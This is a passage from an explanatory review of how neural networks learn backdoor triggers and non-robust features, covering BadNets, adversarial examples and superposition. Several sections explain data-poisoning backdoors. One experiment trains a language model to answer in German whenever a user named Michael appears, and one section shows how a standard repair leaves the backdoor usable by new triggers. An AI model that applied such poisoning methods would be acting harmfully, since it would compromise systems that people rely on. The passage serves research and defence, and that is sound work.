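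They also derived a formula for a network with one hidden layer and a common type of nonlinear unit. If a feature has signal strength a, and the two classes lie at +μ and −μ on it, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ. A feature that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations, including very little variation within each class, and it predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to but not by how much. For a purely linear network, the same analysis predicts no preference for available features.

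Lim and colleagues reach a different conclusion about linear networks. They show that a network learns a shortcut early if most of the training examples share it. Their analysis splits what the network learns into independent components, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast training fits it. The remaining error in a component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t is the training time. If one component has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the slower component still has 63% of its error when the faster one's error has fallen to 1%. A shortcut shared by most of the training examples has a large eigenvalue, so its error shrinks quickly.

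Lim and colleagues find that the other features do not catch up with the early leader, because examples within a group vary. Suppose one group contains 45% of the examples and another 5%, in perpendicular directions and each at a distance of 1 from the origin. If the variation within groups is 0.5 on the same scale, their formula gives the larger group's direction a weight of 0.47 and the smaller group's a weight of 0.09. With almost no variation, both weights are close to 1. Lim and colleagues point out that Hermann and colleagues assumed such small variation.

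A planted trigger has both properties to a high degree. It is perfectly reliable among the pictures that contain it, and its fixed pattern is easy to detect. In the patched-digit dataset, Lim and colleagues found that the shortcut became more available as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to a 7-by-7 square. This agrees with the earlier finding that faint or tiny triggers need more poisoned pictures.

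But these theories explain shortcuts that most of the training data share, and a trigger may appear in 1% of the data or less. In the analysis by Lim and colleagues, each group contributes to the eigenvalue its share of the data multiplied by the square of its signal strength. A trigger in 1% of the pictures would therefore need ten times the signal strength of a feature present in all of them to be learned as fast. The linear neuron analysed by Seddik and Seddik depends on the same product. Rare triggers succeed because they are strong and because no clean picture shows them with a different label, so ease of detection is only part of the reason.

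### How clean data can strengthen a trigger

Clean pictures don't directly change the trigger's weight, but they can affect it indirectly. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger.

In one experiment, researchers took a small network that could already recognise handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that figure to 60.5%. On test pictures without the patch, the network almost never output 7. Adding 9,000 more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead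 lowered the figure from 9.8% to 6.2%, so more data alone does not explain the rise.

In the original poisoned set, every digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label 7. The rules "looks like 0 to 4" and "has the patch" predicted the label equally well, so a network could fit the data with either. The clean pictures of 0 to 4 ruled out the first rule.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a model that has two weights, one for the task (here, the shapes of the low digits) and one for the trigger. Training also penalises changes to the weights. They assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than the trigger, so that a small change to the task weight has a large effect and incurs only a small penalty. With poisoned data alone, the cheapest solution is to credit the behaviour almost entirely to the task. The share of the behaviour credited to the trigger is

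L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, a and c set the penalties for using the task and the trigger, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated. The clean data hold the task weight down, and the poisoned examples, which still have a high loss, then push up the trigger's weight.

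An experiment with a language model followed this pattern. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

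The formula doesn't explain everything they observed. A second language model learned the German habit without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists, which the formula rules out. When the training data gave risky financial advice, poisoned examples alone caused bad behaviour, and clean data mainly confined it to prompts with the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, which is compatible with these results if no other feature competed strongly with their trigger for credit. So far the evidence comes from two fairly small language models and one small digit classifier.

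### What forms inside the network

Training can produce something like a weight dedicated to the trigger, even though a real network has none set aside in advance. The first layer of an image network consists of filters, small pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole picture. In the BadNets digit experiments, some of these filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. This suggested that only a few units in the deeper layers would signal its presence, and experiments with the traffic-sign network confirmed it. Some methods for finding poisoned data use these differences in internal activity between inputs with and without the trigger.

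The detectors don't require an exact copy of the planted pattern. Wu and colleagues moved a BadNets patch to different places in CIFAR-10 images. In some networks, a patch in the top right corner set off a backdoor planted with a patch in the top left, but a patch in either bottom corner did not. This result did not hold on a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Clarke and colleagues looked for the trigger's effect in the internal representation of their German-speaking models. They defined a "German direction" as the way the original model's representation moves when it is told to answer in German. In a model trained on poisoned and clean lists together, the name Michael shifted the representation a long way, mostly along this direction, while other names shifted it much less and almost at right angles to it. In a second model, trained on poisoned lists alone, all names produced a small shift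 towards German, slightly larger for Michael. Their two-weight model predicts the second model's result when training links the behaviour to the task.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, applied a similar idea to image classifiers. They averaged the internal representations of clean pictures, did the same for those pictures with the trigger added, and called the difference between the two averages the "backdoor direction". They then moved the representations of 100 clean pictures along this direction without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance between the two averages, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. The result means that one average direction works for many different pictures, although a high probability at the full distance is expected because pictures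 with the trigger lie there.

Many other patterns can produce the same internal shift, because a network condenses thousands of pixel values into a representation with far fewer numbers. Abad and colleagues searched for small changes to each picture that would produce the target label and move the representation along the backdoor direction. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, the search succeeded for 99.78% of pictures. They then applied a standard repair method, which reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 7% and 10%, about the same as guessing. New patterns found by the same search still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time.

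These alternative patterns are triggers in a slightly different sense from the red square, because the search tailors each one to a single picture. Their success rate also doesn't prove that they use the backdoor. An ordinary adversarial attack that aimed only for the target label, ignoring the backdoor direction, succeeded on 98% or more of pictures for the same kind of network and backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack might use the backdoor or might just make a cat look more like a dog to the network, and that the success rate alone doesn't show which.

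## What a working trigger proves and what it does not

Networks learn triggers easily, and a trigger determines the output almost every time it appears. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that a feature is truly useful just because it helps with classification.

### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier that relies on a trigger reliably gives the desired label, so the trigger is useful for classification.
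2. The trigger is meaningless, because it has nothing to do with what the picture shows.
3. A meaningless feature is not truly useful.
4. Therefore, some features that are useful for classification are not truly useful.

The red square is a valid counterexample to the claim that whatever predicts well is meaningful. That claim covers every feature, so a single feature that predicts well and means nothing refutes it, even if the feature is artificial. The square would refute the claim even if nobody had ever attacked a real system with one.

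But the argument shows only that some predictive features are meaningless. A cat's ears also help with classification, and the argument doesn't show that they are meaningless. Nor does it show this about the faint patterns behind adversarial examples. To show that one of these patterns is meaningless, we would need another premise, that it shares whatever makes a trigger meaningless. That can't be the fact that it predicts well, because ears predict well too.

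Li and colleagues treat the trigger as one reason to doubt non-robust features, then propose testing whether a feature helps under several different ways of training. They call it "reasonable to assume" that truly useful features, such as those people use, would pass. That assumption doesn't follow from the trigger example and needs its own support.

### Four meanings of "truly useful"

Researchers disagree about what is wrong with a feature like the red square. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and sorted their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation doesn't carry over to new data. In 36% it was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a person wouldn't use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Only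 4% used the usual statistical definition, which calls a correlation spurious if it is not causal.

Harm is a separate matter, because a correlation can be accurate and still do harm. Bell and Wang's example is software that detects abusive messages. Minority groups really are frequent targets of abuse, so mentions of them do predict it, but a filter that relies on those mentions will also penalise innocent messages. The other complaints suggest four things that "truly useful" could mean:

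- The feature is predictive, meaning that it is correlated with the correct label on natural data. These are pictures that nobody has tampered with, from the same source as the training pictures.
- The feature is stable, meaning that it keeps predicting the correct label when conditions change.
- The feature is relevant, meaning that it is tied to what makes the label correct. It is part of the thing the label names, or a mark that the thing itself produces.
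- People use the feature when they assign the label.

A feature can be predictive without being stable. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place on the patient before the X-ray. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the classifier could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone.

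Bell and Wang point out that any correlation is absent from some possible set of data, so requiring complete stability would make every correlation spurious. Researchers therefore have to choose which changes matter. For example, a feature may remain predictive in another city but not on another continent.

A feature can also be predictive and stable without being causally relevant. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both depend on the phase of the moon. A model could predict changes in the tide fairly well from the brightest moonlight of the night, and this relationship is likely to last even though moonlight doesn't affect the tide.

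Relevance takes the most judgement. A feature may be causally connected with the label and still not be relevant, as the waterbirds example used by Steinmann and colleagues shows. A bird's body and abilities make it a waterbird and also lead it to live near water, so the water in the background is partly a result of what the bird is. But the same bird photographed over land is still a waterbird. In a similar case from medical imaging, *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains as a known shortcut, because models have used them to detect a collapsed lung. A patient usually has a drain because a doctor has already found the problem and begun to treat it, so the drain is closely connected with the diagnosis but doesn't help with patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

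### Five features compared

The table applies the four meanings to five features. The last row assumes that the sign is real, which is hard to establish in practice.

| Feature | Predictive on natural data | Stable when conditions change | Relevant to the label | Used by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | No | No | No | No |
| Grass behind cows | Yes | No | Only indirectly | As a hint |
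| Imperceptible texture | Often | Usually much less | Disputed | No |
| A cat's ears | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Real sign of disease that doctors cannot see | Yes | Probably, but needs testing | Yes | No |

The trigger has a "no" under stability because the table is about predicting the correct label. A sticker on a real stop sign worked against the BadNets network, and the backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, but in both cases the trigger predicted only the model's answer.

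The last column has "as a hint" for grass because people use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but that missing context affects people much less than it affects networks.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) gives a cat's ears as an example of a strong feature that people easily perceive, unlike textures that look like random noise to us. Even ears aren't perfectly stable, since a cat can face away from the camera or hide its head behind a cushion.

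The evidence for the entries on imperceptible textures comes partly from medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data in which only non-robust features matched the labels. On ordinary images, the networks' accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59.24% for a set of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. When the test images were altered by blurring, added noise, changes in contrast and similar effects, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on most of the five datasets but stayed high for pneumonia.

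Networks that could use every feature in the images also lost accuracy when the images were altered, falling from 88.55% to 24.89% on the tissue images. Adversarially trained networks, which rely mainly on robust features, started lower, at 76.08%, but fell only to 45.78%. Non-robust features therefore helped on ordinary images and probably hurt on altered ones. Mouton and colleagues used small images and artificial alterations. They did not train the networks to handle those alterations, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. They also did not test the networks on images from other hospitals.

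Researchers dispute whether such textures are relevant, because a pattern that looks like noise can still be part of the object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, they are more like ears than like a red square, even though a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

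### The objection from unmodified data

The trigger is not meaningful in any of the four senses, so it is a clear example of a meaningless feature but perhaps a poor analogy for other features. Under the first premise, a trigger is useful because it produces the desired label, but it is the attacker who wants that label. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 example, the square always predicted the attacker's label in training but carried no information about a test picture's true class.

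A critic can therefore say that the argument uses "useful for classification" in two senses. In the premises it means predicting the labels in a tampered dataset, but readers will take the conclusion to be about predicting correct labels. On this view, triggers show only that a network trained on false labels learns something false. The non-robust features in the medical experiments, unlike the trigger, predicted correct labels on ordinary images.

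Steinmann and colleagues' account of triggers supports part of this objection. They distinguish the ground-truth distribution, the world as an ideal sample would show it, from the distorted version that a real dataset captures. The correlation between a trigger and its target label is absent from the ground truth and exists only because an attacker distorted the data.

The main reply is that usefulness is always relative to a distribution. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) explicitly defines both usefulness and robustness "on distribution D". In the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, y is the recorded label, and the formula has no separate term for what the picture shows. The square therefore counts as useful on the poisoned training set and on any test set from the same poisoned collection.

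The reply shows that a feature can be useful, as formally defined, without being meaningful. The critic's requirement that the data be natural is sensible, but it isn't part of the definition. A developer who collects millions of pictures from the internet may also have no practical way to check that the data are natural.

The reply doesn't settle whether a feature that is predictive on natural data could still be meaningless, because a trigger isn't such a feature. Ordinary shortcuts show that it could. Nobody tampered with the pneumonia X-rays or gave them false labels, and the hospital token still helped predict the diagnosis on new X-rays from the same hospitals. But the token has nothing to do with the state of a patient's lungs, and it stopped helping at other hospitals. Replacing the trigger with the token in the argument avoids the objection, and the conclusion becomes that some features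 that predict correct labels on natural data are not truly useful.

How well a trigger represents an ordinary shortcut depends on where the shortcut comes from. Steinmann and colleagues call a spurious correlation sampling-induced if it comes from how people collected the data. For example, a photographer's signature might appear on every picture of a waterbird and on no picture of a landbird. A trigger's correlation with the label is a deliberate version of this, and both correlations disappear in properly collected data.

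A world-induced correlation is one that also exists in the ground truth, like the one between waterbirds and water. Triggers are a weaker analogy for this kind of correlation. Cows spend much of their time on grass, so grass is real evidence for "cow", and a careful observer with a blurry photograph would be right to take it into account. The mistake is to rely on grass so heavily that one fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

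Imperceptible textures could be of either kind, and we can't tell which from the trigger example. Their good average performance doesn't settle the question either, because an average can hide many individual failures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard models there. The same kind of feature can therefore raise overall accuracy and cause errors on some unaltered images.

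### Is human use a fair standard?

Li and colleagues give the features people use as their example of truly useful features. This is a reasonable starting point for everyday objects, because people made categories like "dog" and their judgement largely determines whether a picture shows one.

There is also an older philosophical reason to trust familiar features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects the debate to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two claims differ only on cases nobody has observed yet. Similarly, a clean classifier and a backdoored one can give the same output on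 every clean picture and differ only when the trigger appears.

Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that our ancestors survived partly because they noticed reliable similarities, so the features that strike us as natural have a good record. Buckner points out that this supports relying on familiar features but doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are unreliable. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. These contrasts are real and may matter a great deal to a bird choosing a mate.

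Medicine provides a more practical test, because a later diagnosis can show whether a model was right about something doctors had missed. REDMOD, a model developed at the Mayo Clinic, measures the texture and structure of the pancreas in CT scans to look for cancer before a tumour is visible. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports that the independent test set contained 63 patients later diagnosed with the cancer and 430 without it. According to the BMJ Group, whose journal *Gut* published the study, REDMOD detected 73% of the cancers, compared with 39% for radiologists. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD detected 68% and radiologists 23%.

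If the model has found a real sign of cancer that people can't see, a rule that only features used by people are truly useful would exclude it. Geirhos and colleagues similarly say that the aim in medicine may be to improve on human performance rather than copy it.

The evidence that this sign is stable is encouraging but incomplete. REDMOD produced the same result for 90–92% of scans when researchers compared scans of the same patient taken months apart. In two outside groups of people without cancer, it correctly cleared just over 81% of 539 patients and 87.5% of 80. Because nobody in these groups had cancer, the figures don't show how many cancers the model would catch elsewhere. The patients were also not ethnically diverse. Mayo Clinic researchers have begun a study that follows high-risk patients over time, which should give a better estimate of missed cancers and false alarms.

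Other invisible patterns show why good predictions alone don't prove that a model uses meaningful features. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that standard models could learn to predict patients' race from medical images, although experts know of no obvious sign of race in them. If a disease is more common in one racial group in the training data, a model could use such a pattern to predict the disease without detecting diseased tissue.

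In another experiment, researchers trained a network to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that it did so with moderate accuracy, though nothing in a knee would plausibly show whether someone dislikes beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that the models in this research relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Trying to remove these cues helped only slightly, and the models found other hidden patterns.

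We often can't say exactly which features a model should share with people, because there is no complete account of how people recognise objects. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research has studied people in wealthy Western societies, and that some findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the tests elsewhere.

Human use of a feature doesn't guarantee its relevance either. Buckner describes getting visual migraines, which produce a jagged, shimmering shape in the field of view, while cycling through a particular forest in Germany, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. The migraines happened nowhere else during that stay, so the shape was a perfect sign of being in that forest, even though Buckner's own visual system produced it.

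Buckner calls patterns like this artifacts. Unlike random noise, they carry information, but they come partly from the way a system records or processes its input. A lens flare, for example, shows roughly where the light is but also depends on the camera. Buckner suggests two checks to separate artifacts from real features: whether the feature appears under many different methods, and whether changing it changes anything else that matters. Medicine that removed the shimmering shape would not change the forest. Neither check requires people to be able to see the feature, so researchers can apply both to a texture in a CT scan.

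## Are patterns people cannot see like triggers?

The faint patterns behind adversarial examples look as meaningless to people as a red square does. But unlike a trigger, they might carry information about what a picture really shows. Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether they do.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The experiment tests whether a network can learn to recognise ordinary objects from the faint patterns alone. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

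1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick a new class for it, such as "frog".
3. Change the pixels slightly until the network answers "frog". A person still sees a dog.
4. Relabel the altered picture "frog", and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels, then test it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

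If the alterations only exploited flaws in the first network, they would contain no information about real frogs. The new network would then do no better than guessing, which gives 10%. It did much better, both on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a few broad classes:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
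| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random relabelling, a picture of a dog is as likely to be labelled "truck" as "frog", so the dog's visible shape barely helps predict the new label. With fixed relabelling, every dog is labelled "frog", and each of the other classes gets one set replacement. The shape of a dog then predicts "frog" perfectly in training, and a network that relied on shape would call every real dog a frog and score zero. A score of 43.7% means that on many test pictures the network followed the faint patterns even though the visible shapes pointed to a different label.

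### Filtering the training data

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They began with an adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features, and recorded its internal representation of a training picture, such as one of a dog. They then took a random, unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network represented it in nearly the same way as the dog picture. They labelled the result "dog" and added it to a "robust" training set. Any feature that the robust network ignored came from the random starting picture, so it had no connection with the label.

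Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attack. As a control, the researchers built a "non-robust" set in the same way from an ordinary network. The pictures in this second set mostly looked like the random starting pictures, and training on them gave good accuracy but almost no resistance.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. In the table, an attack of size 3 can change each colour value by at most 3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

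| Training | No attack | Attack of size 3 | Attack of size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original set | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original set | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The robust set helped only against weak attacks. To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robust set to build another training set by the same method. The new pictures looked like their random starting pictures, as they do when the method uses an ordinary network. The network apparently still relied on fragile features, even though its training data should have contained few of them. The researchers propose that robust features are partly made up of useful fragile ones, so a dataset cannot contain robust features without fragile ones. If so, filtering the data can weaken the fragile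 features but not remove them.

### Why vulnerability depends on people

Ilyas and colleagues call the faint patterns features because they help to classify new, unaltered pictures. Ordinary training does not distinguish these patterns from features people can see, such as ears. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon, because people decide which changes are too small to matter.

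They proved a version of this for two classes of data that each follow a bell curve. As an invented example, suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two independent measurements. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first measurement alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, and the second alone 98%.

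The best classifier adds the first measurement to 40 times the second and answers "cat" if the total is positive. It is right about 99% of the time. A typical cat scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers the first measurement by 0.2, the score falls to 4.8 and the answer is still "cat", but lowering the second by the same amount drops the score to −3 and changes the answer to "dog".

The two changes are equally small in absolute size, but relative to how much each measurement normally varies, the change to the second is 20 times larger. The classifier is vulnerable because the attacker's limit applies to the absolute size of a change, not to its size relative to the normal variation in the data.

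This view may also explain why an attack on one network often fools others, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures that had been altered to fool one particular network and given fixed new labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

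### The replies of 2019

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiments, with replies, in August 2019. In their overview, Engstrom and colleagues contrast two explanations of adversarial examples. A network might respond strongly to a pattern that predicts nothing in ordinary pictures, which would be a bug that better training could fix. Or the pattern might be useful, in which case fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They argue that the relabelling results show bugs can't fully explain adversarial examples, because a network can't learn to classify real pictures from patterns that predict nothing about them.

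Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that part of the accuracy may also come from faint traces of robust features such as colour. For example, altering a dog towards "frog" might make the picture very slightly greener, and a new network could learn from many such traces. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a simple classifier on the relabelled pictures using only those features. This simple classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling.

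Leaked robust features can therefore explain some of the result with random labels. Goh called 23.5% a weak lower bound on the leakage, since more complex robust features might leak more. The comment compares this figure with a total of 88%, but that matches the Restricted ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leaked share could be larger than the comparison suggests. With fixed labels, Goh found no leakage, since 6.81% is below chance, and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that case.

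Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had designed fixed relabelling partly to deal with this problem. In their example, a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the new labels are random, the feature's correlation with them starts at 0, and shifting the feature by 0.1 towards each new label raises the correlation to 0.1, which a network could learn from. If all cats are relabelled "dogs" and all dogs "cats", the same shift raises the correlation only from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the original class.

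Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for alterations that fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still give the right answer. When the change to each pixel was limited, these alterations fooled the network they were designed for 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary alterations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

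Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with both types of alteration. The table shows how often the new network gave ordinary test pictures their true label and how often it gave them the replacement label their class had received in training.

| Alteration | Limit on | True label | Replacement label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | Each pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
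| Ordinary | Overall change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | Overall change | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's alterations, the network learned from the visible shapes and called real dogs "frogs", since the alterations gave it nothing useful to learn.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought the result supported their account, because other networks learned nothing from the alterations that no longer fooled them. They added that networks trained with fixed relabelling rely more on fragile features than on robust ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary alterations fit this claim when the attack limits the overall change, but not when it limits the change to each pixel. How strongly a network relies on fragile features therefore seems to depend on the attack that produced its training data.

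Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile features, in which a network had to tell all-black pictures (pixel value −1) from all-white ones (+1). Each picture had a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. This vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, and a network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

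In another comment, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network in the relabelling experiment was just copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying individual weights. It could copy the features the old network uses, but this would help it classify ordinary pictures only if those features were useful.

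### Telling bugs from features

The exchange did not settle how many adversarial examples in practice are bugs. Crawford and colleagues developed a way to estimate this. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' outputs. They measured how much an alteration changed this average. A score near 1 means the altered picture differs from the original as much as ordinary pictures of the two classes differ from each other. A score near 0 means the alteration mainly affects the attacked network, which the researchers treat as a sign of a bug.

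For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks of size 1 scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at size 3, 14.5% at size 5 and 0.2% at size 8. The weakest attacks therefore mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones mostly change features that separately trained networks share.

The two types of alteration also differ in how well they survive small changes to the picture. When Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, pictures with ordinary alterations kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Pictures altered by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label.

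A training method that makes networks less sensitive to small changes in their weights reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at size 1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to manipulate the shared features, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled it. This supports the idea of two separate weaknesses, although the researchers expect many attacks to exploit both.

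The score depends on the assumption that anything separately trained networks have in common comes from useful features in the data. Networks of the same design might also share flaws, so a high score is weaker evidence of a useful feature than success in the relabelling experiment. Crawford and colleagues also repeated that experiment, and their new networks scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

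### Many features in a small space

Recent work on superposition offers a different reason why networks might share a weakness. Superposition means that a network stores more features than its internal representation has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the representation, but there is not enough room for all the directions to be at right angles. When later layers read off one feature, they also pick up a little of the others. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, the reading for feature j is

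a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where the sum covers all the other features and v_j · v_i measures how much two directions overlap.

In ordinary pictures, most features are absent, so this interference is small. An attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly. If feature j overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, raising each by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for j, and the network responds as though j were present at full strength.

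Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In a standard image network, they could estimate superposition only indirectly, by training a second network to split the image network's representation into separate features. The second network did this more accurately when the image network was robust. In the last layer, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

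*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies small classifiers for which the best attacks can be calculated. When the representation had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks succeeded when there were fewer dimensions than classes, and their directions closely matched the calculated ones.

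The researchers also varied which features tended to appear together in the data. When features were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. With a strong pattern of correlations, the networks arranged the features almost identically, and the rate rose to 98%. So when an attack fools several networks, the cause could be a shared way of storing features as well as the usefulness of a particular pattern.

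The evidence from larger image classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues used the directions of the classes in the final layer to predict how an attack aimed at one class would affect the others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when they compressed the representation to two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it. Their main tests do not cover interference in earlier layers.

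Superposition is compatible with the relabelling results. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an adversarial alteration combines many useful features that interfere with the target, so a new network can learn something real from it. They did not test this theoretical explanation. Superposition would, however, change what "non-robust" means. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of features in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it.

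### Medical images and ordinary photographs

These fragile features also occur outside everyday photographs. Mouton and colleagues used the same relabelling method on medical images, with alterations of at most size 4, and the networks did well above chance on all five types of image. However, they chose the new labels at random, and Goh had shown that random relabelling can leak robust features, so fixed relabelling would give firmer evidence.

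The comparison with adversarially trained networks does not depend on relabelling. Across the five types, discouraging the use of fragile features lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points. For retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60% on ordinary images but rose from 27.72% to 60.90% on altered ones. Fragile features might help a hospital that always uses the same scanner but hurt one that receives images of varying quality.

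*Natural Jammers* studies how fragile features mislead networks on unaltered pictures. It compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 5,002 photographs (10.00%). The reverse was true of 2,140 photographs (4.28%), which the researchers call "jammed". The ordinary network's extra features therefore helped more often than they hurt.

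To test whether fine detail was responsible, the researchers blurred the photographs by filtering out their finest patterns. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the jammed photographs correctly. Part of this gain may be a selection effect, because the network had by definition been wrong on every jammed photograph, so no change could lower its score. A stronger filter reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only it had classified correctly.

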